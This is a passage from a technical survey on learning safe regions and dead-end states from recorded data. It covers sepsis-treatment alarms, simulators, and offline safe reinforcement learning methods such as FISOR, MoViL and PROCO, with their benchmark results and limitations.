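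Neither study tested its alarms at a second hospital. The 2023 data come from the same Boston hospital as the 2021 data and cover 2008 to 2019, so the two periods overlap. Dead-end discovery learns from what doctors did, so agreement between the studies is weak evidence of how the method would perform where doctors treat patients differently. Fatemi and colleagues also say that they had not checked how their method's results vary between demographic groups, and that no clinicians had reviewed the treatments it flags as ones to avoid.

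Both teams warn against using the flags to deny anyone treatment. Fatemi and colleagues write that even red flags should not be taken as exact mathematical dead-ends. They want the flags to draw a doctor's attention to a patient while there may still be time to act. Given the weaknesses of the evidence, this is also the safest use. A false alarm would then take up some of a doctor's attention, but a patient could die if someone took it as a reason to give up.

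The wider field has similar problems. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, call evaluating learned sepsis treatments a severe challenge. *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy* (2023), which used records from Amsterdam, calls for validation at other hospitals before any bedside test. Pulick and colleagues did validate their ward models elsewhere, training them on three health systems and testing them on a fourth, where the area under the curve was typically between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on the treatment.

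Some of the newest sepsis research has gone back to recommending treatments. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* groups patients by risk so it can advise on those with little history. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) uses language models to propose treatments.

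### Simulated patients with known answers

We can't observe a real patient's true p*, but we can calculate it in a simulator. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) built one, *ICU-Sepsis*, from the records of about 17,000 sepsis patients in the same database that Fatemi and colleagues used. It has 716 patient states and 25 treatments, the same number of treatments as Fatemi and colleagues had. Its complete table of transition probabilities is public, so we can find p* for every state using the backward calculation for known rules.

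The rewards are the same as for the R-network, so the value of a state is the highest achievable chance of survival from it. This chance averages 0.88 over the states in which patients arrive, compared with 0.78 under the simulated doctors. The average p* is therefore 0.12, compared with a failure probability of 0.22 under the doctors. These numbers apply only to the simulator, and Choudhary and colleagues warn against drawing medical conclusions from it.

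A researcher could use the table to test dead-end discovery properly. The simulated doctors would produce a log, the learner would make its estimates from that log alone, and the researcher would compare them with the true values. The researcher could also add the problems described above, for example by letting the simulated doctors withdraw care from some patients or react to a hidden sign of severity, and measure how wrong the estimates become.

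The simulator is limited as a test of this kind because Choudhary and colleagues kept only treatments that doctors had used more than 20 times in a given state. They replaced the effect of any other treatment with the average effect of those they kept. This is why choosing treatments at random works as well as the simulated doctors do, with a survival rate of 0.78. The simulator also leaves out any rescue that doctors rarely tried, so its p* corresponds to p_log in the real hospital.

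Exact dead-ends are probably rare in the table as well. Each state combines about 300 recorded steps on average, and a single route to survival through the recorded transitions is enough to rule out a dead-end. Checking the estimates of p* across all 716 states would be more informative than counting correctly identified dead-ends.

In the simulator, ordinary Q-learning needed about 286,000 patients before its results settled, with a survival rate of 0.84. It needed about 17 times as many patients as the original records contain, even though it could try any treatment.

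*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) offers a more detailed simulator in which a patient's condition changes continuously and treatment can change at irregular times. Its sepsis version tracks six physiological variables and has separate models for individual patients. It scores treatment by organ failure and monitors blood lactate for safety, so a researcher would first have to decide which states count as failures. Because the simulator adds unbounded random noise, calculating the true dead-ends would also require a time limit. A fine grid over six variables would be impractically large, so the researcher would have to approximate even the true dead-ends.

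## How are viable states learned from logs that contain failures?

Robotics researchers have developed several methods that use the same backward calculation as when the rules are known, but replace the transition rule with log entries, some of which end in failure. In small simulated systems, the researchers can check the result against the true viability kernel.

### A safety value that can be learned

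The Hamilton-Jacobi value V(s), the worst violation that the agent cannot avoid, is hard to learn directly. Its equation has more than one solution, so repeated updates need not correct a wrong first guess. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, therefore add a discount factor γ:

V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{ h(s), V(s′) }

Here h(s) is the current violation, positive in failure states and zero or negative elsewhere, and s′ is the state after the best action. *λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues after each step. Each update multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the estimates converge to a single solution from any starting guess. That solution approaches the exact value as γ approaches 1. Fisac and colleagues checked their results against analytic and numerical solutions,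 and learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 variables, too many to solve on a grid.

However, discounting makes danger look smaller. The present violation h(s) is never larger than the exact value, so mixing it in can only lower the result. Viable states still have values of zero or less, but a dead-end may too. For example, with h = −d, the car at (2, 3) has an exact value of 1, because even with full braking it ends up one cell over the edge. Its discounted value is −2(1 − γ) + γ², which is 0.61 for γ = 0.9 but −0.11 for γ = 0.7, so the dead-end looks safe at the lower discount factor.

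*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki et al., 2026) avoids this by discounting each violation according to when it happens. In discrete time, the update for avoiding failure becomes max{h(s), γV(s′)}. Because γ is positive, multiplying by it doesn't change a value's sign, so dead-ends stay positive, and (2, 3) gets γ². But the values still shrink with distance. With γ = 0.99, a violation of 1 that is 500 steps ahead contributes only 0.007, which a small error in a neural network could turn negative.

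### Judging a state by its recorded actions

As in dead-end discovery, both updates depend on the best action at s′, which may not be in the log. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced FISOR, which uses the update of Fisac and colleagues but estimates V(s′) only from actions in the log.

FISOR does this with reversed expectile regression. An ordinary average gives equal weight to squared errors above and below the estimate. FISOR instead gives a weight of τ to errors from recorded actions that are less dangerous than the current estimate and 1 − τ to errors from those that are more dangerous. With τ = 0.9, the safer actions count nine times as much. As τ approaches 1, the estimate approaches the value of the safest recorded action.

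At τ = 0.9, the expectile can still be far from the value of the safest action. The benchmark logs record costs but no distances to danger, so Zheng and colleagues set h to −1 in safe states and 25 in unsafe ones. Suppose a third of the drivers at (3, 3) brake and stop, while the rest go over the edge. The safest action has a value of −1 and the others have values close to 25. The plain average is about 16 and the expectile is about 3.7. Because the expectile is still positive, the method would classify a viable state as non-viable. If a table stored these estimates exactly, about 74% of the recorded actions would have to be safe before the state counted as viable. With τ = 0.99, about 20% would be enough.

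The same choice of h determines how far ahead the method can detect failure. A state that is certain to fail in n steps has a discounted value of 26γⁿ − 1. With γ = 0.99, this is positive only up to n = 324, so a state certain to fail later than that would count as safe.

FISOR uses the estimated boundary to train its policy. In states that FISOR classifies as viable, the policy imitates recorded actions that earned high rewards, excluding any classified as unsafe. In all other states, it ignores rewards and favours the actions with the smallest expected violation. When Zheng and colleagues left out this second part, the agent's cost rose on all six tasks they tried, from 0.26 to 4.61 on one of them. An agent therefore still needs a policy for states classified as non-viable, partly because some of them are recoverable.

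### One horizon at a time

*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) returns to shrinking sets instead of using a single safety value. Its method, MoViL, starts with all non-failure states and then repeats four operations. In round k, it checks whether the agent can stay safe for k more steps.

In each round, the method first labels every log entry (s, a, s′). The label is 1 if the step involved no failure and s′ belongs to the set of viable states from the previous round, and 0 otherwise. A failure therefore affects states one step further back in each round. Because labels are always 0 or 1, the effect of a failure does not fade with distance the way it does under discounting.

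A neural network then learns to predict the label from the state. Training weights positive labels much more heavily than negative ones, by a factor of 199 in the main experiments, so that the network does not miss rare escapes. This inflates its scores, so if 10% of the logged actions at a state have a positive label, the ideal output at that weight is 0.96 instead of 0.10. The third operation, calibration, reverses this inflation with a formula and corrects the remaining error with one number fitted to separate recordings. The result estimates the share of logged actions at a state that lead into the previous set.

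Finally, MoViL keeps a state if this share is at least p_min, which Wang and Zhang set to 0.1. It also keeps any recorded state that is followed in the log by at least k safe steps in a row, whatever the network predicts. This second rule protects against removing a state by mistake, which is permanent and may cause earlier states to be removed too. A state kept by mistake can still be removed in a later round.

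If the drivers on the dry road chose each action equally often, and the estimates were exact, the shares would be:

| State (d, v) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 0 | – | – | – |
| (2, 3) | 33% | 0 | – | – |
| (5, 4) | 100% | 33% | 0 | – |
| (3, 3) | 67% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The rounds eliminate the three dead-ends one after another and keep the viable state (3, 3). Braking twice from (5, 4) keeps that state from being eliminated in rounds 1 and 2, but not in round 3, because the driver's third move is a crash.

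Once the set stops changing, two more networks estimate whether a given action leads into it. The agent normally follows a policy that imitates the best low-cost recordings. If the lower of the two estimates for its action is below 0.99, the agent compares ten candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost, without checking whether that action's estimates reach 0.99.

### When the learned set is correct

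Wang and Zhang prove that MoViL recovers viable states under certain conditions. Transitions must be deterministic. There must be a set C of safe states where, from every state, the behaviour policy has a probability of at least α of taking a safe step that stays in C. In every round, the calibrated estimates may be too low by at most ε₋ and too high by at most ε₊. If

ε₊ < p_min ≤ α − ε₋

then the learned set contains all of C and, in the limit, nothing outside the viability kernel. If C is the whole kernel, the method finds the kernel exactly. (The theorem also needs some technical conditions, such as a closed set of safe states.)

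For the drivers who choose at random, C can be the whole kernel, because they brake a third of the time and braking never leads out of the kernel. This gives α = 1/3. With p_min = 0.1, the estimates may be up to 23 percentage points too low or just under 10 points too high, and the method separates (3, 3) from (2, 3) correctly.

If the drivers brake only 5% of the time, the guarantee no longer covers (3, 3). Protection may save the state itself if the log contains a driver's full stop, but with continuous positions and speeds, many similar states will be missing from the log. Lowering p_min to 0.05 would help only if the estimates were never more than 5 percentage points too high. If nobody braked at all, (3, 3) drops out even if the brakes work.

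The error bound is the hardest condition to check because it applies to every state still in the set, including states far from any log entry. For those states the network extrapolates, and there are no recordings to check its errors against. If the network gives an unfamiliar dead end a share of 15%, that state may remain in the set.

When transitions are random, the learned set can include states from which failure cannot be reliably avoided. On the icy road, braking at (3, 3) works 90% of the time, so with random drivers 30% of the recorded actions there lead to (1, 2). The state therefore stays in the set in every round, even though its lowest achievable risk, p*, is 27.1%. For this car, the method would find the states that are not dead-ends, a much larger set than the kernel. The action test would detect some of the risk, since braking at (3, 3) scores 0.9 and fails the 0.99 threshold.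 But holding the speed at (6, 3) would pass because it always leads to (3, 3), even though this raises the lowest achievable risk from 3.7% to 27.1%. Wang and Zhang state that their theorem does not cover random transitions.

### A test against the true boundary

Wang and Zhang measured accuracy on a Dubins car, a standard model of a vehicle that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The car has to avoid a round obstacle. Its state has just three variables, two for position and one for direction, so they could compute a reference kernel on a grid of about 331,000 points. MoViL and FISOR learned from the same 200,000 recorded transitions. El-Hajj and colleagues' method used the known rules of motion instead.

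| Method | Overlap with the reference | Non-viable states called viable | Viable states called non-viable | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 99.3% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
| FISOR | 94.5% | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |
| El-Hajj and colleagues | 99.1% | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |

The overlap is the number of states in both the learned and the reference set, divided by the number in at least one of them. MoViL scores best on this measure, but it doesn't distinguish between two kinds of error that have different consequences. An agent that mistakes a viable state for a non-viable one takes a detour, whereas the opposite mistake may lead it into a dead-end that it notices only when no action can help. In this test, FISOR made only the first kind of error, and MoViL made both.

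The overlap also hides the dangerous errors, dead-ends classified as viable, because non-viable states were rare. The published rates imply that roughly 90% of test states were viable, so a method that called every state viable would have an overlap of about 90% while missing every dead-end.

Wang and Zhang attribute FISOR's caution to its continuous values, whose zero line need not match the true boundary. The expectile probably contributes too, because only sharp steering avoids a crash close to the obstacle, so few of the recorded actions there are safe, and with τ = 0.9 that is too few for FISOR to classify the state as viable. FISOR also trains two danger estimates and uses the higher one, which makes it more cautious. Discounting is an unlikely cause, since it would make unsafe states look safe.

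The test provides little evidence about distant failures, which are the main reason to use MoViL's binary labels. The overlap levelled off after about ten rounds, so nearly all the dead ends must have led to a crash within about ten steps.

### Seventeen benchmark tasks

For larger systems, researchers usually compare agents on DSRL, a public collection of logs for safe offline learning. Wang and Zhang used eight of its tasks with simulated robots, which run along a corridor or around a circle, and nine with simulated road traffic. Rewards run from 0 for the worst recording in the log to 1 for the best, and an agent may fall outside this range. A cost of 1 means that the agent just reached the permitted total, which was 10 cost units per episode. The averages were:

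| Method | Reward, robots | Cost, robots | Reward, driving | Cost, driving | Tasks over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQL | 0.57 | 1.71 | 0.64 | 4.37 | 15 |
| CDT | 0.73 | 1.41 | 0.44 | 1.18 | 11 |
| LSPC | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.09 | 8 |
| CPQ | 0.33 | 3.10 | −0.06 | 0.12 | 4 |
| FISOR | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 1 |
| GSCO | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0 |
| MoViL | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0 |

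BCQL, CDT and CPQ control the expected total cost, while LSPC and GSCO build safety into a model that generates actions. MoViL had the lowest average cost in both groups and the highest average reward of the methods that stayed within the limit on every task. Its rewards ranged from 0.30 to 0.95 and its costs from 0 to 0.11. On the task where a drone flies in a circle, it earned a reward of 0.47, less than GSCO (0.59) and FISOR (0.60). CPQ had a low cost in driving, but its agents earned less reward than the worst recording, so a low cost alone does not show that a method performs well.

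FISOR's only violation, a cost of 1.26 times the limit on an easy road with dense traffic, is somewhat suspect. Zheng and colleagues reported a cost of 0.25 times the limit on the same task. Their limit was half as high, so the actual cost was about a tenth as large. In their test, FISOR stayed within the limit on all 26 tasks. The comparison evidently depends on who trains and runs the agent.

These scores are for whole agents, of which the learned boundary is only one part. To separate its contribution, Wang and Zhang ran the imitating policy without the action test on the eight robot tasks. It earned more reward than the full method, but its cost came close to the limit. Always choosing the candidate with the lowest predicted cost did worse than the full method on both reward and cost. The viability estimates therefore help. Removing the calibration raised the cost, and removing the protection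 of recorded safe stretches raised it further and reduced the reward.

The tasks also involve little that is irreversible. An agent that breaks a rule, such as by leaving its corridor, incurs a cost and can continue. Even MoViL's worst result, 0.11, corresponds to about one cost unit per episode, which is harmless here but would be unacceptable if each unit were a fatal accident.

### Safety with a budget

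FISOR and MoViL look for states from which the agent need never violate the constraint. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) extends the idea to agents that may incur a limited expected cost. It adds the remaining budget δ to the state. A state is safe for that budget if some policy keeps its expected future cost at or below δ, and the agent may choose only actions that meet the same condition. If going over the cliff has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, the lowest expected cost without discounting is p*(s). The safe states for a budget of 0 are then the viability kernel, and a budget of 0.3 adds (3, 3) on ice.

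When outcomes are certain, the agent subtracts each cost from its budget. When outcomes are random, doing so can leave the agent with no permitted action. For example, braking is allowed at (3, 3) with a budget of 0.3. If braking fails, the car is at (0, 3), where the expected cost of 1 exceeds the budget, which is still 0.3.

Brahmanage and Kumar therefore carry over only the surplus, here 0.3 − 0.271 = 0.029, and add it to the lowest expected cost of the next state. The new budget is 0.219 if the brakes work and 1.029 if they fail. Their probability-weighted average is still 0.3. The agent always has a permitted action, and its expected cost stays within the original limit.

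According to Brahmanage and Kumar, the method matches or outperforms earlier ones on the DSRL tasks and on historical records of ships in the Singapore Strait. It suits limits on things that add up, such as fuel use or minor delays. When a failure is fatal, the budget is a permitted probability of death, and the agent will use it up if doing so earns more reward.

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) keeps FISOR's way of finding the boundary but changes how the agent uses it. It replaces FISOR's slow action generator with a single-pass one that is more cautious where the estimated danger is higher. The resulting agents stayed within the cost limits on all the DSRL tasks tested, but any errors in the boundary would still affect the improved policy.

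### What the logs have to contain

The good results depend on logs that few real operators would produce. For the Dubins car, Wang and Zhang started some trips near the obstacle and often steered as hard as possible, so the log contains many near misses and crashes. In a smaller navigation test, Zheng and colleagues took half their data from a trained agent and half from an untrained one.

Researchers can sometimes collect such data on purpose. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) estimated a safety boundary from recordings of a real vehicle in extreme manoeuvres. They then used this boundary to train a controller, which kept larger safety margins than the alternatives on slippery surfaces.

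Learned viable states are hard to check, because a reference kernel is available only for systems small enough for a grid, which are the ones that need learning least. Nobody knows the true boundary on the DSRL tasks, so a low cost may mean that the agent located it accurately or only that it stayed far away. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) reports false-safe rates for simulated aircraft, but its agent learns by trial and error rather than from logs.

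MoViL cannot learn a boundary from a log that contains no failures. Every label in every round would be 1, so a perfectly trained network would never remove a state.

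## Can the boundary be learned from logs that contain no failures?

People who run dangerous machines try to keep failures out of their logs, but those logs can still contain dead-ends. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe how this happens when someone stops a robot that is about to hit an obstacle. The recording ends in a state that counts as safe, although the robot's momentum would have caused a collision a moment later.

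Suppose an engineer stops the car near the cliff at (2, 3) by pulling on a cable. If the recording ends there, the log contains a dead-end labelled safe. If the recording continues but leaves out the cable, the log shows a driver braking at (2, 3) and the car coming to a standstill, which looks like proof that the state is viable. Marking each intervention as a failure would restore some of the lost information, but it would also mislabel some viable states, because cautious engineers sometimes step in when the driver could still have stopped.

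A log without failures is not enough on its own to learn the boundary, because environments with different dead ends can produce the same log. Researchers have tried to supply the missing information by describing failure in words or studying what careful experts avoid. They have also tried keeping the agent close to recorded states.

### A description of failure and a learned model

Xue and colleagues' method, PROCO, is an addition to existing offline learners such as FISOR. FISOR works backward from recorded violations, so without any it has no basis for rating one state as more dangerous than another. PROCO supplies artificial violations, which requires a model that predicts the result of an action and a rule for identifying unsafe results.

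To build its model, PROCO trains seven neural networks on the log to predict the next state, then keeps the five that do best on recordings set aside for testing.

A large language model writes the rule as a short program. The model receives an explanation of the robot's sensor readings, the safety requirement in plain words, and an instruction to be somewhat stricter than the requirement. PROCO then checks the program against data. The program must flag all of 100 real unsafe samples and between 10% and 30% of the safe entries in the log. If the program fails either check, the language model receives the result and tries again, up to ten times.

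In one task, a robot has to push a box while staying at least 0.3 metres away from hazards. The first program used exactly that distance and flagged only 2% of the safe entries. The second used 0.6 metres and flagged 40%, and the third used 0.45 metres. In another task, a walking robot has to stay below a speed limit. The first program missed two of the 100 unsafe samples even though it had a 5% safety margin, because the sensors report only the speed at the end of each step and the robot can briefly go faster in between. The final program used a margin of 15%.

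A stricter rule makes dead-ends easier to find because fewer predicted steps separate them from a flagged state. Suppose the program flags every car on the last cell before the cliff. From (2, 3), all three actions then lead to a flagged state or over the edge in one move, whereas a braking car would take two moves to crash. But the rule also makes the viable state (3, 3) look like a dead-end, because a car there can stop only on the last cell.

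PROCO next generates simulated failures. Starting from logged states, it takes the action that the current policy would choose, adds random noise and predicts the result. It keeps the simulated step only if the program flags at least one of the five networks' predictions. It also relabels the log with the program, so some logged states now count as violations.

Finally, FISOR's backward update runs on both the log and the imagined steps. For an imagined step, the update uses the most dangerous of the predicted next states. The imagined steps affect only this safety estimate. The policy still learns about rewards and actions from the real log, so model errors cannot directly distort what it learns from the log.

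Xue and colleagues prove that, with a discount factor close enough to 1, this update classifies every dead-end as unsafe if two conditions hold. First, every dead-end must lead to failure within a fixed number of steps whatever the agent does, which Thomas and colleagues also assume. Second, the predictions must always include the true next state, which nobody can verify for actions missing from the log. Another theorem allows for prediction errors, but its guarantee weakens with every step between the dead-end and the failure.

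### Seventeen tasks without unsafe data

Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 12 navigation tasks with obstacles or hazards and 5 tasks in which robots must run without exceeding a speed limit. They deleted all unsafe data from the logs but kept dead ends that had not yet led to a violation. Rewards and costs are on the same scales as in the earlier benchmark, and a task counts as safe if the cost is at most 1.

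| Learner | Reward alone | Cost alone | Safe tasks alone | Reward with PROCO | Cost with PROCO | Safe tasks with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 0.36 | 4.44 | 0 | – | – | – |
| LSPC | 0.38 | 6.99 | 2 | 0.19 | 1.44 | 8 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 4.96 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 12 |
| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 |

The first row is perhaps the clearest evidence that training on safe-only logs can produce unsafe agents. An agent that imitated violation-free recordings exceeded the cost limit on every task. FISOR did even worse, because it optimised for reward and identified no states as dangerous.

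With PROCO, FISOR became safe on 15 tasks but lost most of its reward. On six of the 17 tasks, its reward was 0.03 or less, about the same as the worst recording in the log. Some of the lost reward was available only to agents that broke the rules, but it is also easier to keep a robot safe when it achieves almost nothing.

The written rule accounts for most of the improvement. When Xue and colleagues left out the dynamics model and used the program only to relabel the log, FISOR's average cost fell to 1.27, and seven tasks were safe. Adding the imagined steps lowered the cost to 0.60 and made eight more tasks safe. A small number of real failures helped little. When the researchers put back 10% of the deleted unsafe data, FISOR without PROCO still had an average cost of about 7.

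PROCO still used 100 unsafe samples per task to check the program, so the test included some failures. Without any checking, the average cost was 1.45 and only eight tasks were safe. A program checked only against the safe entries would need no failures, and its results would probably fall between those with the full check and those with none.

The approach also requires a rule that a program can compute from the recorded observations. This is easy for distances and speeds. Xue and colleagues say that PROCO does not yet work with camera images, because current models cannot turn them into sufficiently accurate cost functions. In medicine, death is easy to define, but writing a program that identifies which predicted blood values are close to death is much harder.

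### Where the data end

The model has to predict failures, but the log contains none. Its errors also accumulate when one prediction builds on another. PROCO's main results use imagined sequences of a single step. With two steps the average cost rose from 0.60 to 0.87, and with five steps to 4.41. The increase came from the navigation tasks, where the model is less accurate. All five running tasks stayed within the limit.

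Using several networks helps if their predictions differ for unfamiliar actions, but the networks all learn from the same log and can make the same mistake. If nobody in the log braked at speed 3 or more, all five might extrapolate from lower speeds and wrongly predict that the brakes will work.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give an example of a model extrapolating badly. They trained the model on images of a simulated car that had to avoid two regions, but the data never included the car entering one of them. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove into that region, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere. A learner that relies on this prediction will classify driving into the region as safe.

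Even a perfect model of the dynamics would not be enough. *RAVL* reports that existing offline methods that learn from simulated sequences fail completely when they use the true dynamics instead of a learned model. The cause is what the paper calls the edge-of-reach problem, in which some states appear only at the end of simulated sequences. The learner uses the values of these states to estimate the values of earlier ones, but it never simulates an action from them, so nothing corrects errors in their values.

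For example, a one-step sequence might take the car from (5, 2) to (2, 3). If (2, 3) does not appear in the log, its value is a guess, even if the model predicted the move accurately. PROCO's strict rule helps if the program flags the final state, but the problem remains for dead ends further from failure.

### What careful experts avoid

A careful expert avoids dead-ends, so the states the expert never visits are a clue to where the dead-ends are. Inverse constraint learning uses this clue when the expert's reward function is known but the expert's constraints are not. It trains an agent to pursue the same reward without constraints, then trains a classifier to distinguish the agent's states from the expert's. It marks the states that only the agent visits as forbidden, trains a new agent on the same reward with those states off limits, and repeats the process.

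Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that under ideal conditions the learned constraint is the backward reachable tube, which includes the dead-ends as well as the failure states. Many researchers had assumed it was only the failure states, such as the positions of trees that a driver avoids. A driver who never goes over the cliff never enters (2, 3) either, because every route from there leads over the edge. Forbidding only the failures therefore permits the same policies as forbidding the whole tube, so no amount of safe driving can show which rule the expert had in mind.

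The best possible classifier gives each state the score

c(s) = log( ρ_agent(s) / ρ_expert(s) )

where ρ measures how often each of them visits the state. The score is infinite if the agent visits a state and the expert never does. In Qadri and colleagues' proof, this is true of every state in the tube and no others.

This is what a learner without recorded failures needs, but the proof makes strong assumptions about the expert. The expert must visit every viable state at least sometimes, or the method will forbid the ones it never visits. If all the experts brake early, nobody visits (3, 3), and the method classifies it as a dead-end. Combining demonstrations of many different tasks reduces this problem. The expert must also never enter a dead-end, so logs with last-minute interventions are unsuitable. A single recording that ends at (2, 3) would give that state a finite score, and the method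 would treat it as permitted.

Qadri and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car that had to get past a round obstacle, using demonstrations for about 200 start-goal pairs. They compared the inferred region with a tube computed on a grid of 8 million points. The two looked similar, with errors where demonstrations were sparse. Both regions were larger for a less manoeuvrable car. For a very agile car, the tube almost coincides with the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues think this is why earlier researchers believed they had recovered the failures themselves.

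The tube depends on what the vehicle can do, so a tube learned from one vehicle does not transfer safely or efficiently to another. Suppose a learner infers from the original car that speed 3 requires three free cells. A car with better brakes might need only one, so the rule would keep it out of states it could easily handle. A heavier car might need six, so it would already be in a dead-end at (5, 3), which the rule permits. A planner for the heavier car could look further ahead and avoid ever entering the old car's tube. Qadri and colleagues show that this would generally make it too cautious, because it would also avoid states from which it could enter that tube but still not crash. They suggest collecting demonstrations from vehicles with different abilities and keeping only the states that all of them avoid, which should approximate the true failures.

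The method also needs an environment in which the unrestricted agent can break the rules. Qadri and colleagues used a simulator. For sepsis, Fang and colleagues replaced the simulator with a model that learns from treatment records and generates sequences that may violate the doctors' unwritten rules. An ordinary reinforcement learning policy changed the vasopressor dose by more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute in 21% of its recommendations, compared with 2.45% for physicians. Fang and colleagues report that the inferred constraint eliminated these abrupt changes and excessive doses. This made the policy more like the doctors' practice, but it does not show that the avoided doses lead to dead ends, because doctors may also avoid a treatment that is unfamiliar.

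### Staying close to the data

An agent can also treat everything unfamiliar as forbidden, without any notion of failure. Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, build a filter that does this for robots with cameras. They assume that the log contains no dead-ends, which is a stronger requirement than containing no failures. For their driving test, they collected the data by hand to make sure that no recording included a car bound to hit a wall.

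The filter uses a barrier function, which is positive in familiar states and negative elsewhere. It limits how fast this function may fall, and the limit tightens as the value approaches zero, so the agent has to slow down or turn before it reaches the edge of the data. If a controller's action would break the limit, the filter replaces it with the closest action that wouldn't.

Castañeda and colleagues need examples of unfamiliar states to train the function. They first train an imitation model to estimate how likely each action is in each logged state. They then pick unlikely actions, predict the state each one leads to after one step, and label those states unsafe. The label means only that the demonstrators would probably not have gone there, so this method, like other pessimistic ones, can rule out an escape that nobody tried.

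In the driving test, a controller that always drove straight ahead spent 81% of the time touching the walls of a corridor with corners. The filter reduced this to 1.6%. In a simpler navigation test, it reduced the time in collision or out of bounds from 47% to 0.3%. A filter that only blocked actions unlikely under the imitation model reduced these figures to 8.8% and 2.5% respectively at its strictest setting, while interfering considerably more. It evaluated each action separately, so it could not restrain the agent early. Castañeda and colleagues acknowledge that their filter doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay within the data.

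*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) applies the Hamilton-Jacobi calculation to camera images. Its latent safety filter uses a world model, which compresses each image into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how that state changes. A classifier marks some latent states as failures, and the filter learns a safety value from sequences the world model generates. The classifier needs examples of failure, so this version does not work with a log that contains no failures.

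Seo and colleagues extend the filter by treating uncertain predictions as failures too. Several networks predict the next latent state, and a transition counts as unfamiliar if their predictions differ by more than a threshold. The backward calculation then finds the states from which the agent could not avoid an unfamiliar transition.

In one experiment, a filter learned the boundary from 1,000 safe recordings of a simulated car and no failures. It correctly classified 93% of the safe states and 95% of the unsafe ones, so a boundary can be learned without failures when the system is small and the recordings cover the safe region well. However, the accuracy depends heavily on the filter's threshold. Raising it by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states that the filter recognised to 43%.

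Success-only data were less effective on a harder task, in which a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. The results from 1,000 starting positions were:

| Filter | Failed | Did not finish | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Uncertainty, successes only | 28% | 1% | 13.5% |
| Known failures only | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| Known failures and uncertainty | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |

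Avoiding unfamiliar situations worked about as well as learning from recorded failures, and combining the two worked better than either alone. But one attempt in five still failed with the combined filter, which overrode more than a third of the actions.

A filter can also adjust its caution while the robot is working. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, compare each predicted latent state with the one the robot then observes. If recent predictions have been poor, their filter considers a wider range of possible states and bases its decision on the most dangerous one. These comparisons provide information that the log did not contain, but only after the robot has started to act.

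### The price of caution

A filter that blocks everything unfamiliar also blocks many harmless actions. The number depends partly on which information from the images the world model retains. If a safe situation and a dangerous one have the same latent state, a filter that relies on this state must block both or neither.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measured this effect in a maze where a ball has to reach a goal without touching the walls or a movable block. The study used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same push was safe in one and dangerous in the other. A filter based on an ordinary world model could not tell the two scenes apart in any pair. The block was visible in the images, but the model had not kept it in its latent state.

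They then adjusted three filters so that each accepted about 2% of dangerous actions:

| Filter | Safe actions blocked | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% |
| On the ordinary world model | 30% | 39% |
| On a world model that also learned from danger labels | 32% | 32% |
| On a separate network that learned only from danger labels | 16% | 72% |

With the separate network, the ball reached as many goals as without a filter, and it touched the walls or the block in 7% of episodes instead of 48%. Caution therefore need not make an agent less useful. But the separate network learned from a log in which about 17% of the actions were dangerous, and a safe-only log contains no such examples.

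Mootz and colleagues also needed dangerous examples, because they set their filter's threshold using the scores of dangerous actions kept out of training. This gives a statistical limit on how often the filter will accept a similar action. Seo and colleagues set their threshold using only familiar recordings, so their guarantee limits how often the filter will mistake familiar behaviour for unfamiliar. With a log that contains no failures, an engineer can measure how often a filter interferes unnecessarily, but not how often it will miss a dead end.

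## Can an agent learn which actions can be undone?

Most of the methods so far need someone to define failure, or at least a log known to be free of it. But a learner can search a log for irreversible transitions without knowing which of them are harmful, because the log shows whether the world ever returned to an earlier state.

### The order of events

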